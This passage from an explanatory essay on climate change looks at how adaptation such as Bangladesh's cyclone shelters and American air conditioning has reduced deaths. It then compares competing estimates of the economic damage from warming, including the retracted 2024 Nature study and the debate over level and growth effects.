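| Bhola, 1970 | 300,000–500,000 | Vague radio warnings and hardly any shelters |
| 1991 cyclone | About 140,000 | Trained volunteers, but only a few hundred shelters |
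| Sidr, 2007 | 3,400–4,200 | A few thousand shelters and about three million people evacuated |
| Amphan, 2020 | About 26 | More than 12,000 shelters and about 2.4 million people evacuated |
| Remal, 2024 | About 20 | Around 800,000 people evacuated |

Warnings alone did little good in 1970. Neil Frank and S. A. Husain estimated that about 90% of people in the area knew a storm was coming, but only around 1% took refuge in a strong building. The broadcasts had not made clear how high the water would rise, and most villages had no strong building. In 1972 the new government and the Red Cross set up a programme of volunteers who carry warnings from house to house and help people leave. It now has about 76,000 volunteers, half of them women.

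The best evidence that **shelters** save lives comes from the 1991 storm. Caryn Bern and colleagues collected information on 1,123 people in the worst-hit area. Nearly 22% of those who did not reach a brick or concrete building died, while everyone who reached one survived. All of these people went through the same storm, so differences between storms can't explain the result, but those who reached a building may have been stronger or had less far to go. Children under ten and women over 40 were the most likely to die.

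Researchers know less about the effect of roads and schooling. After Cyclone Sidr, some families said they had stayed home because the nearest shelter was too far or the road was too bad, so better roads probably saved lives in later storms. Many shelters double as schools, which gives villages a reason to maintain them. Erich Striessnig, Wolfgang Lutz and Anthony Patt compared 125 countries and found fewer disaster deaths where more young women had been to secondary school. Educated women may be more likely to understand a warning and persuade their families to act on it, but countries that educate girls also tend to be better governed, which could also explain the lower death tolls.

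Bangladesh was lucky with some of the later storms. The geographer Bimal Paul pointed out that Sidr's surge was shorter than the one in 1991 and that the storm came ashore partly over mangrove forest, while Amphan's centre made landfall in India. But luck can't explain most of the difference in deaths. Six months after Sidr, Cyclone Nargis, which was similar in strength, killed about 138,000 people in neighbouring Myanmar, where the military government had built few shelters, issued poor warnings and then obstructed foreign aid.

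In 1991, Bangladesh's economic output was only about $300 per person, so a country doesn't have to be rich to save most of its people from storms. Protecting homes and farmland has proved harder. Cyclone Aila killed about 190 people in Bangladesh in 2009, but it broke the embankments around some farmland in the southwest, and salty tidal water flooded the land twice a day for up to two years.

### Heat deaths and air conditioning

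Americans have adapted to heat mainly by cooling their homes. *Adapting to Climate Change* (Barreca, Clay and colleagues, 2016) found that the effect of a day averaging above 80°F (about 27°C) on the death rate fell by 75% over the 20th century, almost entirely after 1960. Home air conditioning explained essentially the whole decline. It spread at different times in different states, which helped the researchers separate its effect from other changes. They estimate that about 14,000 more Americans would die each year if hot days were still as deadly as they were before 1960. In an early version of the study, they found that wider access to electricity and health care made no apparent difference on extremely hot days.

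This progress seems to have stalled. Using American county records since 1968, Burke, Zahid and colleagues (2024) found in *Are We Adapting to Climate Change?* that days averaging 30 or 35°C became less deadly until the 2000s, but have since become almost as deadly as they were in the 1970s and 1980s. About nine in ten American homes already have air conditioning, so it can't spread much further, and some poor households can't afford to run theirs.

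Heat still kills many people in Europe's rich, stable countries. Researchers at the Barcelona Institute for Global Health estimate that it killed more than 60,000 Europeans in the summer of 2022, about 48,000 in 2023 and nearly 63,000 in 2024. Only about a fifth of European homes have air conditioning. Still, the same institute estimated that the 2023 toll would have been 80% higher if Europeans had remained as vulnerable as they were at the start of the century.

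France improved its heatwave warnings and care of old people after the 2003 heatwave, which killed more than 70,000 people across Europe. Heat has since become much less deadly there. But Burke and colleagues found that France had been far more sensitive to heat than its neighbours and has only caught up with them.

In *Valuing the Global Mortality Consequences of Climate Change Accounting for Adaptation Costs*, Carleton, Jina and colleagues (2022) estimated how much adaptation could reduce future deaths. They measured how the deadliness of a hot or cold day varies with a region's income and usual climate, then assumed that each region will respond to heat as richer and hotter places do today. The table shows the projected effect of 4.5°C of warming on the world's annual death rate in 2100.

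| Assumption | Extra deaths per 100,000 people |
|---|---|
| People are no richer or better adapted than now | 221 |
| Incomes grow | 104 |
| Incomes grow and people adapt to the hotter climate | 73 |
| The same, with the cost of adapting converted into deaths | 85 |

At about 2.4°C of warming, closer to where present policies lead, the estimate with income growth and adaptation is 11 additional deaths per 100,000 people. The central 80% of estimates range from 36 fewer deaths to 62 more, so warming might reduce deaths overall by preventing some from cold.

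Adapting also costs money, and Carleton and colleagues infer how much from people's behaviour. A 30°C day raises the death rate among people over 64 about 15 times as much in Seattle as in Houston. In their data, every home in Houston has air conditioning, compared with 27% in Seattle, because Houston has about 26 such days a year and Seattle has hardly any. The researchers conclude that, for most people in Seattle, the protection isn't worth its price. They use the same reasoning to estimate costs everywhere, though it works poorly where families would pay for cooling over time but can't borrow the money.

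Most of the projected improvement depends on economic growth. Among older people, a 35°C day in 2100 would cause about a quarter as many extra deaths as it does now, and higher incomes account for 77% of that decline. The scenario assumes fairly slow growth, so the projection doesn't depend on rapid growth. But it relies on comparing places with different incomes, and a city that becomes as rich as Houston may take decades to become as well protected. The burden would also be very unequal. At 4.5°C, Carleton and colleagues project about 107 more deaths per 100,000 people in low-income countries and 25 fewer per 100,000 in high-income ones, which would spend nearly three times as much on adapting.

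People in a warmer world use more air conditioning but less heating. Barreca and colleagues warned that the extra air conditioning would speed up warming, since power stations often burn fossil fuels. In *The Climate Adaptation Feedback*, Abajian, Carleton and colleagues (2025) find that changes in energy use as people adapt are unlikely to accelerate warming, and that they lower projected emissions in 85% of countries.

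### Is the same weather doing less harm?

Death rates can fall because people have adapted to the climate or because they have better hospitals and more food. Burke and colleagues therefore tested whether a given change in climate does less damage now than it used to. They examined 21 outcomes, each with at least 20 years of data.

The researchers compared each place with itself over time, as Hsiang and colleagues did for conflict, but estimated the effect of the climate separately for each decade. If people are adapting, harmful effects should shrink towards zero from decade to decade. A person might adapt to heat but not to cold, so the researchers also calculated the average effect of one extra degree, giving most weight to the temperatures people experience most often. A World Bank blog on the study stresses that researchers who look at only one temperature can miss adaptation at others.

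| Effect of the same climate change | Number of outcomes | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Clearly less harmful | 6 | American maize, European wheat, deaths in Europe, American incomes and violent crime |
| Clearly more harmful | 5 | Brazilian maize and soybeans, civil conflict in Africa, American suicides |
| No clear change | 10 | Global farm productivity |

Several of the improvements happened decades ago. Hot weather now increases violent crime in the United States about a third less than it did in the 1980s, but this effect stopped shrinking around 20 years ago. American maize was especially sensitive to heat early in the period, and its sensitivity has fallen little since. In Brazil, the effect of warming on maize and soybean yields roughly doubled between the 1970s and the 2010s, partly because farmers adopted intensive methods without much irrigation. Poorer weather data in the early decades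 may account for some of that increase.

The estimates for the ten outcomes with no clear change are too uncertain to rule out meaningful adaptation. All of the study's death records come from the United States and Europe, which had made many of the easiest improvements before the data begin. The results are therefore compatible with the large fall in disaster deaths that Formetta and Feyen found, much of it in poorer countries.

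Burke and colleagues suggest several reasons for the lack of progress. Some people don't realise how much heat harms them, and others can't pay for protection. Farmers often care more about their average harvest than about losses in a bad year. American farmers now plant maize more densely, which raises yields in most years but increases losses in a drought. Subsidised crop insurance also gives them less reason to guard against heat. Nobody has shown how to stop hot weather from making conflict more likely.

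Burgess, Brown and colleagues, in *The economics of climate adaptation optimism*, object that this test overlooks how much life has improved. Their argument divides the trend in any outcome into three parts:

trend = (sensitivity to climate × rate of climate change) + (sensitivity to wealth × economic growth) + everything else

Burgess writes in his summary, *Economic development is key to addressing climate change*, that the effect of growth is often at least ten times as large as the effect of climate. Brazil's cereal yields, for instance, have more than tripled in 50 years. Suppose one degree of warming used to cut a 100-tonne harvest by 5% and now cuts a 300-tonne harvest by 10%. The loss has grown from 5 tonnes to 30, but the farmer still ends up with 270 tonnes, up from 95. The Breakthrough Institute's *No, Our Adaptation to Global Warming Is Not Largely Fictional* similarly criticizes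 the IPCC for calling adaptation insufficient for crops even though yields have risen steadily.

On the danger of collapse, Burgess and colleagues are more persuasive about normal years, because people live on the total harvest, not the percentage that survives a hot summer. Burke and colleagues' results matter more in bad years, because a world that feeds more people from high but less reliable harvests could be more exposed to the sudden failures that might start a risk cascade.

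Burgess and colleagues also define adaptation very broadly. In a blog post about their paper, Pielke explains that the term includes any change that improves the outcome, whatever the intention. By that definition, a country with a growing economy can adapt without doing anything about the climate, and a long depression would undo much of its adaptation.

Some evidence suggests that people also prepare in response to the danger itself. Hong, Ng and Xu (2025), in *The Return to Adaptation in a Changing Climate*, found that disasters do less damage when they come in clusters, especially in countries where one disaster is a strong predictor of another. They estimate that average national incomes would be several percent lower today without this preparation.

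### Soft and hard limits

The IPCC says adaptation has reached a limit when people can no longer protect something they value from intolerable risk. A limit is "hard" if no measure could work, and "soft" if a measure exists or could exist but the people affected can't obtain it, usually because they lack money or a capable government.

Coral reefs are the clearest example of a hard limit. In water that stays too warm, corals expel the algae that feed them, and many starve. The IPCC expects 70 to 90% of warm-water reefs to disappear at 1.5°C of warming and more than 99% at 2°C. Conservationists can breed hardier corals and shade a few small reefs, but they can't do this across whole oceans. Hundreds of millions of people depend on reefs for food, income or protection from waves. They would have to find substitutes such as farmed fish and sea walls, so the limit for them is a soft one.

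Low-lying islands face both kinds of limit. Many atolls rely on a thin layer of fresh groundwater that floats on salt water, and waves that wash over the island can make this groundwater undrinkable. The IPCC warns that a lack of fresh water could become a hard limit on small islands above 1.5°C of warming. Desalination and raised land can help for a time, as in the Maldives, which has built a new island for its growing population. Tuvalu has about 10,000 people and far less money. A treaty now allows 280 Tuvaluans a year to settle in Australia. Tuvalu's land area grew by about 3% between 1971 and 2014 as waves deposited sand and coral, so the islands may last longer than simple maps of sea-level rise suggest. However, an island can lose its fresh water before it loses its land.

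Adaptation of outdoor work has a hard limit because people can acclimatise to heat only up to a point. Employers can provide shade and rest breaks or move work to the night. A farmer with an air-conditioned tractor can avoid the heat for most of the day, but one who works with a hoe can't. The International Labour Organization estimated in 2019 that the world would lose 2.2% of its working hours to heat by 2030, with the greatest losses in South Asia and West Africa.

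The IPCC expects people to reach more of these limits as the planet warms. At 2°C it projects soft limits for several staple crops, especially in the tropics. At 3°C it projects soft limits for some ways of managing water in many regions, and hard limits in parts of Europe. These losses are serious, but the hard limits it projects at 2 to 3°C mainly concern ecosystems, water supplies and particular places rather than whole large countries. The limits that could endanger a large society are mostly soft, so they depend on money and government.

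### The shortage of money

Developing countries will need about $305 billion a year for adaptation by 2035, according to UNEP's latest Adaptation Gap Report. In 2024 they received $28.2–31.7 billion in international public finance, about a tenth of that amount. Global Issues' *‘The world is not ready’* (2026) notes that the estimate excludes what private businesses need to spend on their own adaptation, which could double the total. Funding grew by only $1 billion between 2023 and 2024, allAfrica (2026) reports.

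Governments agreed in 2025 to aim to triple adaptation finance by 2035. That would provide $85 billion to $120 billion a year, but only 20 to 29% of the need after inflation. UNEP's 2025 report estimated that private investors could contribute about $50 billion a year, up from $5 billion now, according to Down To Earth's *UNEP’s Adaptation Gap Report 2025 warns of deepening crisis*. Planning is further ahead than funding. IISD reports that 172 of 197 countries have a national adaptation plan, strategy or policy. But 36 countries have let theirs go out of date.

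The world could easily afford the full $305 billion, which is about 0.3% of global output and less than a sixth of what the world spent on clean energy in 2024. UNEP's comparison leaves out what developing countries spend from their own budgets, so the real gap is somewhat smaller. Most of the shortage comes from political choices, which governments could reverse but may not.

Some of the best measures are cheap. The World Health Organization estimates that six policies could save 1.6 million lives a year, Global Issues reports. Cleaner air would save about 1.2 million of those lives, and measures such as heat warnings and more reliable water and sanitation would save the rest.

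### Can past success continue?

Rising wealth is the best reason for optimism. Vulnerability falls most steeply as people escape extreme poverty, and billions of people still have much of that improvement ahead of them. Rich countries can expect smaller gains because they already have air conditioning, hospitals and good forecasts, and their progress against heat has slowed. How far warming could slow economic growth is a separate question.

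Countries have already taken many of the cheapest steps. Cyclone warnings and concrete shelters can save lives for very little money, but they can't protect houses, animals or fields. Bangladesh has reduced storm deaths to a few dozen, so they can't fall much further. Its remaining problems include salty soil and sinking land, which cost far more to solve. The United States has also struggled to reduce flood damage. Burke and colleagues found that a given amount of extreme rain causes at least as much damage there as it did in the late 1980s and 1990s.

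The record of adaptation so far is a better guide to the next half degree of warming than to 3°C, because the hazards had not yet changed very much. The world warmed by only about half a degree between the two periods that Formetta and Feyen compared, while present policies would add well over a degree to today's temperature. People mostly learned to cope with familiar kinds of storms and heatwaves. Shelters and cooling will still work in a hotter world, but a sea wall built for the worst flood of the past century may fail in the next century.

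**Maladaptation**, meaning measures that leave people more vulnerable, could also reverse some of the gains. Bangladesh began building embankments around its coastal farmland in the 1960s to keep out salt water. The embankments also kept out the silt that rivers and tides had deposited each year. Auerbach and colleagues found in 2015 that some of the enclosed land had ended up 1 to 1.5 metres lower than the land outside, which is why the water stayed so long after Cyclone Aila. Engineers can let silt back in by opening the embankments for a few years at a time, but farmers can't use their fields during those years.

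Protection like air conditioning prevents many small disasters but can make a rare one worse, because it stops working in a power cut. Brian Stone and colleagues simulated a heatwave in Phoenix, Arizona, during a citywide blackout in which electricity took days to return. In the simulation, about 13,000 people died and roughly half the city's population needed emergency care.

### Adapting without a working state

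Almost every success so far has depended on people to forecast the weather, maintain the power supply and organise help. Much of the world still lacks this protection. In *One-fifth of the world's population at high risk from climate-related hazards*, Hill, Gorgulu and colleagues (2025) found that one-fifth of people are both exposed to extreme weather and living in vulnerable households. This is well below the 3.3 to 3.6 billion people whom the IPCC describes as living in highly vulnerable conditions, because it leaves out vulnerable people who are not exposed. It also leaves out exposed people who can cope.

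War can quickly destroy protection that took decades to build. In September 2023, a storm burst two neglected dams above the Libyan city of Derna and killed thousands of people, possibly more than 10,000. A hydrologist had warned the year before that the dams needed urgent repairs, but rival governments had been fighting over the country for most of the previous decade. In 2011, drought struck Somalia, Kenya and Ethiopia, but only Somalia suffered a famine, partly because the armed group al-Shabaab had banned many aid agencies from the areas it controlled. The famine killed about 260,000 people.

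These countries also receive little help to prepare. The UN Development Programme found that the most fragile states received about $2 per person from the main international climate funds between 2014 and 2021, compared with more than $160 in non-fragile states. Grants to small islands with few inhabitants probably inflate the second figure. Donors understandably avoid places where officials may steal the money or fighters may destroy what it pays for, but this leaves the people in most danger with the least protection.

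The main weakness in using past adaptation to rule out collapse is that forecasts of continued adaptation already assume governments won't fail. Projections such as those by Carleton and colleagues assume that people will keep getting richer and that basic services will keep working. If a government does fail, its people become more vulnerable just when they most need protection, and the resulting damage makes it harder to restore order.

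But a weak state does not always get weaker. Many people in East Pakistan were furious at the government's slow response to the 1970 cyclone, and their anger contributed to the landslide victory of a party seeking self-rule a few weeks later. Pakistan's army tried to suppress the movement, and the war that followed split the country in two. Bangladesh, formerly East Pakistan, then went through a famine in 1974 and several military coups, yet it kept and expanded its network of cyclone volunteers.

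Somalia, too, suffered fewer deaths in its next great drought. The drought killed an estimated 43,000 people in 2022, about a sixth of the toll of the 2011 famine. The rains had failed for longer than before the famine, but aid agencies could reach more people and donors sent large amounts of food and money. Both countries relied on foreign governments and charities, which can replace some of what a failed state used to provide as long as they are not in serious trouble themselves.

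## How much poorer would warming make people?

Estimates of what roughly 3°C of warming would cost the world economy by 2100 range from less than 2% of output to more than half. Nearly all of them compare a warmer future with a richer one without the warming. On the usual assumptions about growth, average income would still be higher in 2100 than it is today. This counts against the idea that gradual warming alone would ruin the world economy, but economists assume most of that growth rather than predict it.

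### Two ways to estimate the damage

The older method adds up the damage sector by sector. Economists estimate how a warmer climate would affect farming, energy use, health and coasts, put a price on each effect, and fit a curve, called a damage function, that relates the total to temperature. William Nordhaus of Yale University, who later won a Nobel prize for such work, published an early estimate in 1991. He put the cost of 3°C of warming at 1 to 2% of GDP and called it an "informed hunch", according to The Economist's *Climate change presents major challenges in calculating its true costs*. A recent version of his model gives 1.6%, or 3.1% with adjustments for tipping points and harms without a market price.

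In *The Paper That Breaks Climate Economics*, Pielke (2026) prefers this method because it shows how each harm is supposed to come about. But the method counts only the harms that someone has listed.

The newer method looks for a direct statistical link between weather and total output. Marshall Burke, Solomon Hsiang and Edward Miguel published the best-known example in 2015. They compared each country with itself in warmer and cooler years, as they had done for conflict, with a model of roughly this form:

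growth = β₁ × temperature + β₂ × temperature² + (a constant for each country) + (a constant for each year) + error

The squared term allows warming to help some countries and harm others. They found that economies grow fastest at an average temperature of about 13°C, so cold countries gain from warming and hot ones lose. They projected that with very high emissions, world income per person in 2100 would be 23% lower than without warming. Barker points out in *Global Non-Linear Effect of Temperature on Economic Production* that this is about nine times Nordhaus's estimate.

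### A smaller economy or slower growth

Much of that gap comes from disagreement about how long the damage lasts. Warming might shrink an economy once, which economists call a level effect, or slow its growth every year, which they call a growth effect.

Suppose a country becomes permanently 1°C warmer. If this has a level effect of 1%, output is 1% lower than it would have been without the warming, and it is still 1% lower after 50 years. If the warming instead cuts annual growth from 2% to 1%, output is 1% lower after one year, 9% lower after ten and 39% lower after 50.

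In the 2015 model, growth depends on how hot a country is, so a country that stays hotter keeps growing more slowly. Other economists relate growth to the change in temperature, so the slowdown ends soon after the warming does. Output falls in a hot year under both approaches, but they differ on whether the country catches up afterwards. That is hard to detect because wars, oil prices and financial crises also affect output. Burke, Hsiang and Miguel themselves cautioned that they couldn't separate the two effects precisely.

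Nath, Ramey and Klenow (2025), in *How Much Will Global Warming Cool Global Growth?*, argue for something in between. Their reasoning starts with how poorer countries get new technology:

technology this year ∝ efficiency × (own technology last year)^(1−ω) × (the world's best technology last year)^ω

Here ω, which lies between 0 and 1, measures how much a country builds on ideas from abroad. If heat makes a country permanently less efficient and ω is zero, the country falls further behind every year. If ω is above zero, the country keeps benefiting from foreign technology, so the gap grows for some years and then stops growing. The evidence favours a value above zero, since rich countries grow at similar rates, and differences in growth between countries usually fade sooner than differences in income, which last for decades.

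Using data from 1960 to 2019, the researchers found that an unexpected extra degree in a hot country lowers GDP by about 1% that year and by slightly more five years later. They project that 3.7°C of warming would reduce world GDP by 8 to 13%. Whether warming lowers the level of GDP or its growth rate matters most in hot regions. In sub-Saharan Africa, the same warming would reduce GDP by 5% if it had only an immediate effect on the level, 88% if it slowed growth permanently, and 21% on the researchers' own estimate.

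### Hot years for the whole planet

Because the constant for each year removes whatever hits every country at once, these models miss any damage that a hot year does worldwide. Bilal and Känzig (2024), in *The Macroeconomic Impact of Climate Change*, therefore compare world output with world temperature directly. The latest version of their paper, from January 2026, works in four steps:

1. They isolate natural swings in global temperature around its long-term trend. These are typically about 0.1°C, according to Breakthrough Journal's *When Activist Research Contradicts the Consensus*.
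2. They track world output in the years after each swing. Scaled up to a full degree, the effect in data since 1960 is a 14% fall in income per person after six years, with a 95% confidence interval of 6 to 22%.
3. The extra warmth partly fades, so they divide the accumulated loss of output by the accumulated warmth. A permanent degree would then cost 22%, or 34% in a longer dataset with fewer countries.
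4. They put the damage into a growth model in which lower productivity also discourages investment. If warming reaches 3°C by 2100, output is 53% lower than without further warming, with a range of 29 to 77%.

They get this result from long-lasting effects on the level of output alone. When they apply the same method to each country's own temperature, a permanent degree of warming lowers output by only about 3%. They think the estimates differ because global temperature, especially ocean temperature, better predicts extreme heat, drought, wind and rain, which account for about half of the estimated damage.

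The weak point is inferring the effects of lasting warming from small natural swings in temperature. El Niño, for example, raises temperatures but also shifts rainfall around the world, so its effects may differ from those of greenhouse gases. Bilal and Känzig report similar results when they exclude El Niño and volcanic eruptions. But the economist Finbar Curtin, who repeated the analysis with Matthew Burgess, found that the results from data since 1960 are sensitive to El Niño. Curtin considers the longer dataset more robust, though it leaves out many of the countries most sensitive to the climate.

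The estimate also implies that world income per person would be over 20% higher today if the planet hadn't warmed since 1960. A gradual loss of that size could go unnoticed, but it is a lot to infer from such small swings.

In *Reconsidering the macroeconomic damage of severe warming*, Neal, Newell and Pitman (2025) added global temperature and rainfall to three existing models. The projected loss in 2100 rose from 28% to 86% in the first model, from 11% to 40% in the second and from 4% to 19% in the third. Their headline figure of 40% matches the second model's result. It compares a very high emissions scenario, SSP5-8.5, with one that keeps warming below 2°C, a difference of nearly 3°C. In the curve they fit, losses rise with the square of the extra warming, so half that difference would cause about a quarter of the damage.

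They suggest that trade usually protects a country from its own bad weather but works less well when many countries have bad weather at once, as when their maize harvests fail together. Bilal and Känzig found no evidence that trade alone could explain the larger losses. Neither team could include a separate constant for each year, so both rely on other controls to separate the effect of hot years from whatever else was happening in the world economy.

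Burgess, Pielke and Ritchie (2022) give one of the lower estimates. In *Catastrophic climate risks should be neither understated nor overstated*, they used work by Matthew Kahn and colleagues to argue that 2.1 to 3.5°C of warming would cost about 2 to 15% of GDP. The table compares the main estimates.

| Estimate | Method | Warming | Loss of world output in 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nordhaus's recent model | Adds up sectors | 3°C | 1.6%, or 3.1% with adjustments |
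| Kahn and colleagues | Past weather, departures from the usual climate | 2.1–3.5°C | 2–15% |
| Nath and colleagues | Past weather, slower growth for some years | 3.7°C | 8–13% |
| Burke, Hsiang and Miguel | Past weather, permanently slower growth | More than 4°C | 23% |
| Neal and colleagues | Past weather, local and global | About 4.6°C instead of 1.8°C | 19–86% |
| Bilal and Känzig | Past global temperature | 3°C | 53% (29–77%) |

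### The retracted *Nature* paper

One of the most alarming estimates did not hold up to scrutiny. In *The economic commitment of climate change*, Kotz, Levermann and Wenz (2024) used 40 years of data from more than 1,600 regions and concluded that the world was already committed to losing 19% of its income within 26 years, whatever happened to emissions. With high emissions, they estimated a loss of about 62% by 2100.

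The paper was one of the most widely reported climate studies of the year. The NGFS, a network of central banks and financial regulators, used the paper's damage function in scenarios that banks use to test their exposure to climate risk. The network's estimates of economic damage tripled, to 15% of GDP by 2050 at 2°C of warming and 30% by 2100 at 3°C, according to Carbon Tracker's *NGFS scenarios and the damage done*.

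Tom Bearpark, Dylan Hogan and Hsiang then repeated the analysis, leaving out one country at a time. For most countries this made little difference, but without Uzbekistan the projected loss for 2100 fell from 62% to 23%, and the loss for 2050 from 19% to 6%, according to *This climate study made a big error* in the Daily Herald. The dataset showed the Uzbek economy shrinking by almost 90% in 2000 and some of its regions growing by more than 90% in 2010. In World Bank figures, the country's annual growth over four decades ranged from −0.2% to 7.7%.

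Kotz, Levermann and Wenz all worked at the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research (PIK). PIK's *Questions and answers about Nature study on economic damages* (2025) traces the false crash of 2000 to a currency conversion mistake for 1995 to 1999. One small country could distort the whole result because this kind of regression minimises squared errors, so failing to fit one 90% swing counts as much as failing to fit more than 300 swings of 5%.

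Kotz and his co-authors corrected the data, added a control for economic trends and estimated a loss of 17% by mid-century, close to their original figure. According to the Daily Herald, Hsiang objected that they had changed the method to get the answer they wanted, and called this "antithetical to the scientific method". PIK says each change responded to a point the critics had raised.

Schötz (2025) pointed out in *Matters Arising* that regions that share an economy tend to grow and slump together, so 1,600 regions provide far fewer than 1,600 independent pieces of evidence. When he allowed for this, the results were no longer statistically significant. The revised analysis allows for links between regions up to 500 kilometres apart, which widens the likely range to 6–31%. Schötz told Retraction Watch (2025) that this still misses links between more distant regions.

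Kotz and his co-authors retracted the paper on 3 December 2025. They agreed that the changes were "too substantial for a correction" and said they would submit a new version. EDHEC Climate Institute's *Climate economics isn’t broken* argues that most journals would have asked only for a correction.

Even without the data from Uzbekistan, the estimated loss for 2100 is 23%, the same figure Hsiang and his colleagues published in 2015, so the retraction doesn't show that warming would do little economic damage. In AFP's *Major climate GDP study under review after facing challenge*, Hsiang said most people consider 20% "a very big number". The retraction does show how easily one country's bad data can get through peer review and into financial planning. One of *Nature*'s reviewers found the results hard to believe but approved the paper anyway.

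### Objections to the high estimates

Richard Tol thinks the high estimates share deeper faults. In *Climate determinism reborn*, he compares them to the old idea that climate alone largely determines how well societies do.

Tol also criticizes what the 2015 model implies about the past. According to the model, without 1°C of warming, Nigeria's income per person would have grown by 2.6% a year instead of 1.3%, and Britain's by 1.6% instead of 2%. Tol says that in the cooler climate of the Industrial Revolution, the model would have Nigeria growing fast and Britain slowly. This is a fair warning against extrapolating, though Burke, Hsiang and Miguel never claimed that temperature was the only influence on growth.

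He also objects to using temperature, which has a strong long-run trend, to explain growth, which has none. When economists use the change in temperature instead, the estimated damage is about a hundred times smaller. And he argues that the constants for each country hide how badly such models fit, because they cancel out implausibly large climate effects within the data. Nobody knows what those constants should be in a future climate.

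In 2021 Richard Newell, Brian Prest and Steven Sexton tested this by hiding part of the data, fitting a model to the rest and checking how well it predicted the hidden part. Of the 800 versions they tried, many performed about equally well, including some with no temperature effect. Among the best performers, models in which temperature affects GDP growth were compatible with anything from an 84% loss of GDP to a 359% gain by 2100, while those in which it affects only the level of GDP centred on losses of 1 to 3%.

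This is good evidence against relying on any single estimate of how warming affects economic growth. It is weaker evidence that the damage is small, because weather explains so little of a country's growth in any one year that a model that includes a real effect may predict growth barely better than one that leaves it out.

Nath and colleagues agree with critics that leaving out earlier years' temperatures can make a lasting level effect look like a growth effect. But when they include those years, they still find losses three to six times larger than estimates that count only immediate damage. Bilal and Känzig don't assume growth effects, so that objection doesn't apply to them. Tol objects that they measure the harm from departures from the temperature trend and then apply it to the trend itself. They acknowledge that their projection assumes expected, permanent warming does the same harm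 as a temporary surprise, and say that earlier studies assumed this too.

Curtin and Burgess (2026), in *The empirically inscrutable climate-economy relationship*, go further and argue that nobody can reliably estimate the damage from past data. El Salvador and Iraq have about the same average temperature, but hotter years go with higher output in one and lower output in the other. The effect also changes as a country gets richer. There isn't enough data to estimate a separate effect for every place and time, so economists pool data across countries. A few extreme events can then sway the result. Dropping six of the more than 6,000 observations in the 2015 study shrinks its estimated effect by about a quarter. Rwanda's genocide happened in a hot year and Armenia's post-Soviet collapse in a cold one, and both influence the model's forecast for the United States.

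Curtin and Burgess conclude that the damage is deeply uncertain, not that it is small. Their argument also undermines some reassuring estimates, including Burgess's own range of 2 to 15%. That range came from a study by Kahn and colleagues, one of three that he and Curtin later found to be unstable.

### What the low estimates leave out

In his first calculation, Nordhaus judged that almost 90% of American output came from activities that the climate would hardly affect, such as manufacturing and most services. Critics answer that the rest of the economy depends on the small part that is exposed. A sector's share of GDP is a reasonable guide to the cost of a small loss but a very poor one for a large loss. Farming is about 4% of world output, but losing half of all food would cost far more than 2% of GDP, because people can't replace food with other goods or services.

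Damage functions also usually rise smoothly with temperature, with no thresholds past which losses suddenly grow. Nordhaus's recent model includes an adjustment for tipping points and unpriced harms that nearly doubles the loss, but the size of that adjustment is a matter of judgment. Estimates from past weather have similar gaps. Nath and colleagues say theirs leave out hurricanes, coastal flooding, the value of lives lost, tipping points, and any migration or supply chain disruption that hasn't happened yet. For countries that are already hot, they also have to extrapolate to temperatures no country in their data has experienced.

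Estimates that add up damage sector by sector usually omit conflict, and regressions include only the violence that past weather caused. If warming made war much more common, neither method would show it. The IPCC's latest assessment found it hard to identify any "robust" range for economic damage, according to the Council on Foreign Relations.

These gaps affect how much warming economists consider worth preventing. In a 2018 lecture, Nordhaus showed 4°C as the best balance of costs and benefits, according to OpenMind's *Bad math is steering us toward climate catastrophe*. The 2023 version of his model gives about 2.7°C. With Neal and colleagues' damage estimates, it gives 1.7°C.

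Some omissions may make the estimates too high, because new crops and cheaper cooling could reduce the damage in ways that past data can't show. But tipping points, worse extreme weather and war would mostly add to the damage, and the economist Martin Weitzman argued that a small chance of catastrophe should matter more than the central estimate. The lowest estimates are best read as covering only the harms that economists know how to price.

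### Poorer than otherwise, or poorer than today?

If income per person grows by 2% a year from 2026, about the world's average since 1960, it will be about 4.3 times today's level in 2100 (1.02⁷⁴). A 15% loss from warming would reduce that to 3.7 times today's level, and a 40% loss would reduce it to 2.6 times. If warming instead cuts growth to 1% a year, income in 2100 will be about 2.1 times today's level, or 52% lower than it would be at 2% growth.

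Under most published estimates, therefore, warming would leave people poorer than they would otherwise have been, but not poorer than people are today. A "40% loss of GDP" means that GDP would be 40% lower than it would have been without that warming, not that the economy would shrink by 40%. Even under Bilal and Känzig's central estimate, people would be about twice as rich as they are now. Only a loss of about 77%, the top of their range, would cancel 74 years of growth. Adrien Bilal told the Harvard Gazette (2024) that "we might still be richer in 2100 than we are today".

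But all of this depends on the growth rate the economist assumes. The table shows income per person in 2100 as a multiple of today's.

| Growth without further warming | No loss | 15% loss | 40% loss | 53% loss | Loss that cancels all growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% a year | 4.3 | 3.7 | 2.6 | 2.0 | 77% |
| 1% a year | 2.1 | 1.8 | 1.3 | 1.0 | 52% |
| 0.5% a year | 1.4 | 1.2 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 31% |

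If growth is slow for other reasons, such as ageing populations or trade wars, a loss from warming that would otherwise have been tolerable could leave people worse off than their grandparents. Carbon Tracker criticizes the central banks' scenarios for assuming strong growth even at high levels of warming. Burgess, Pielke and Ritchie reply that even in the most pessimistic of the standard economic scenarios, income per person more than doubles by 2100 in most countries. That scenario still assumes that growth continues.

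World averages also barely reflect what happens to the poorest people. The countries that the World Bank classes as low-income have well over half a billion people but produce less than 1% of the world's output, so their economies could disappear and the global figure would barely change. In sub-Saharan Africa, income per person has hardly grown since the mid-2010s. If that continued, the 21% loss that Nath and colleagues project for the region would leave people poorer than they are today, when many already struggle to buy food. A small global loss is therefore compatible with the collapse of several states.

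A large loss of output doesn't always bring down a state. Russia's output fell by around 40% in the 1990s and death rates rose sharply, but the state survived. That was an actual fall within a decade, unlike the gradual loss when an economy keeps growing but more slowly than it would have without warming.

None of these models can represent a collapse. They describe economies in which businesses keep investing, people keep trading and governments keep working, while warming reduces output by some percentage. The data since 1960 include the failure of individual countries, but other countries could always still trade with them, lend to them or take in their refugees. Such a model could project an 86% loss without any government falling, or a 5% loss even if one bad harvest would start a war. The models estimate what warming would cost if societies keep functioning, so their results can't show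 that societies will keep functioning.

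## Why are social outcomes harder to forecast than temperatures?

Climate models have predicted the rise in average temperature well for fifty years. Forecasts of famine, mass displacement and political upheaval have often been badly wrong, some too pessimistic and others too optimistic. Social outcomes are harder to forecast because people learn, change their rules and react to the forecasts themselves, whereas physical laws stay the same. An accurate climate forecast is therefore only weak evidence that the same person's forecast of collapse is right.

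### What makes temperature predictable

Energy can't appear from nowhere or vanish, so any heat that the planet absorbs and doesn't send back to space has to stay here, mostly in the ocean. The simplest climate models need little more than that:

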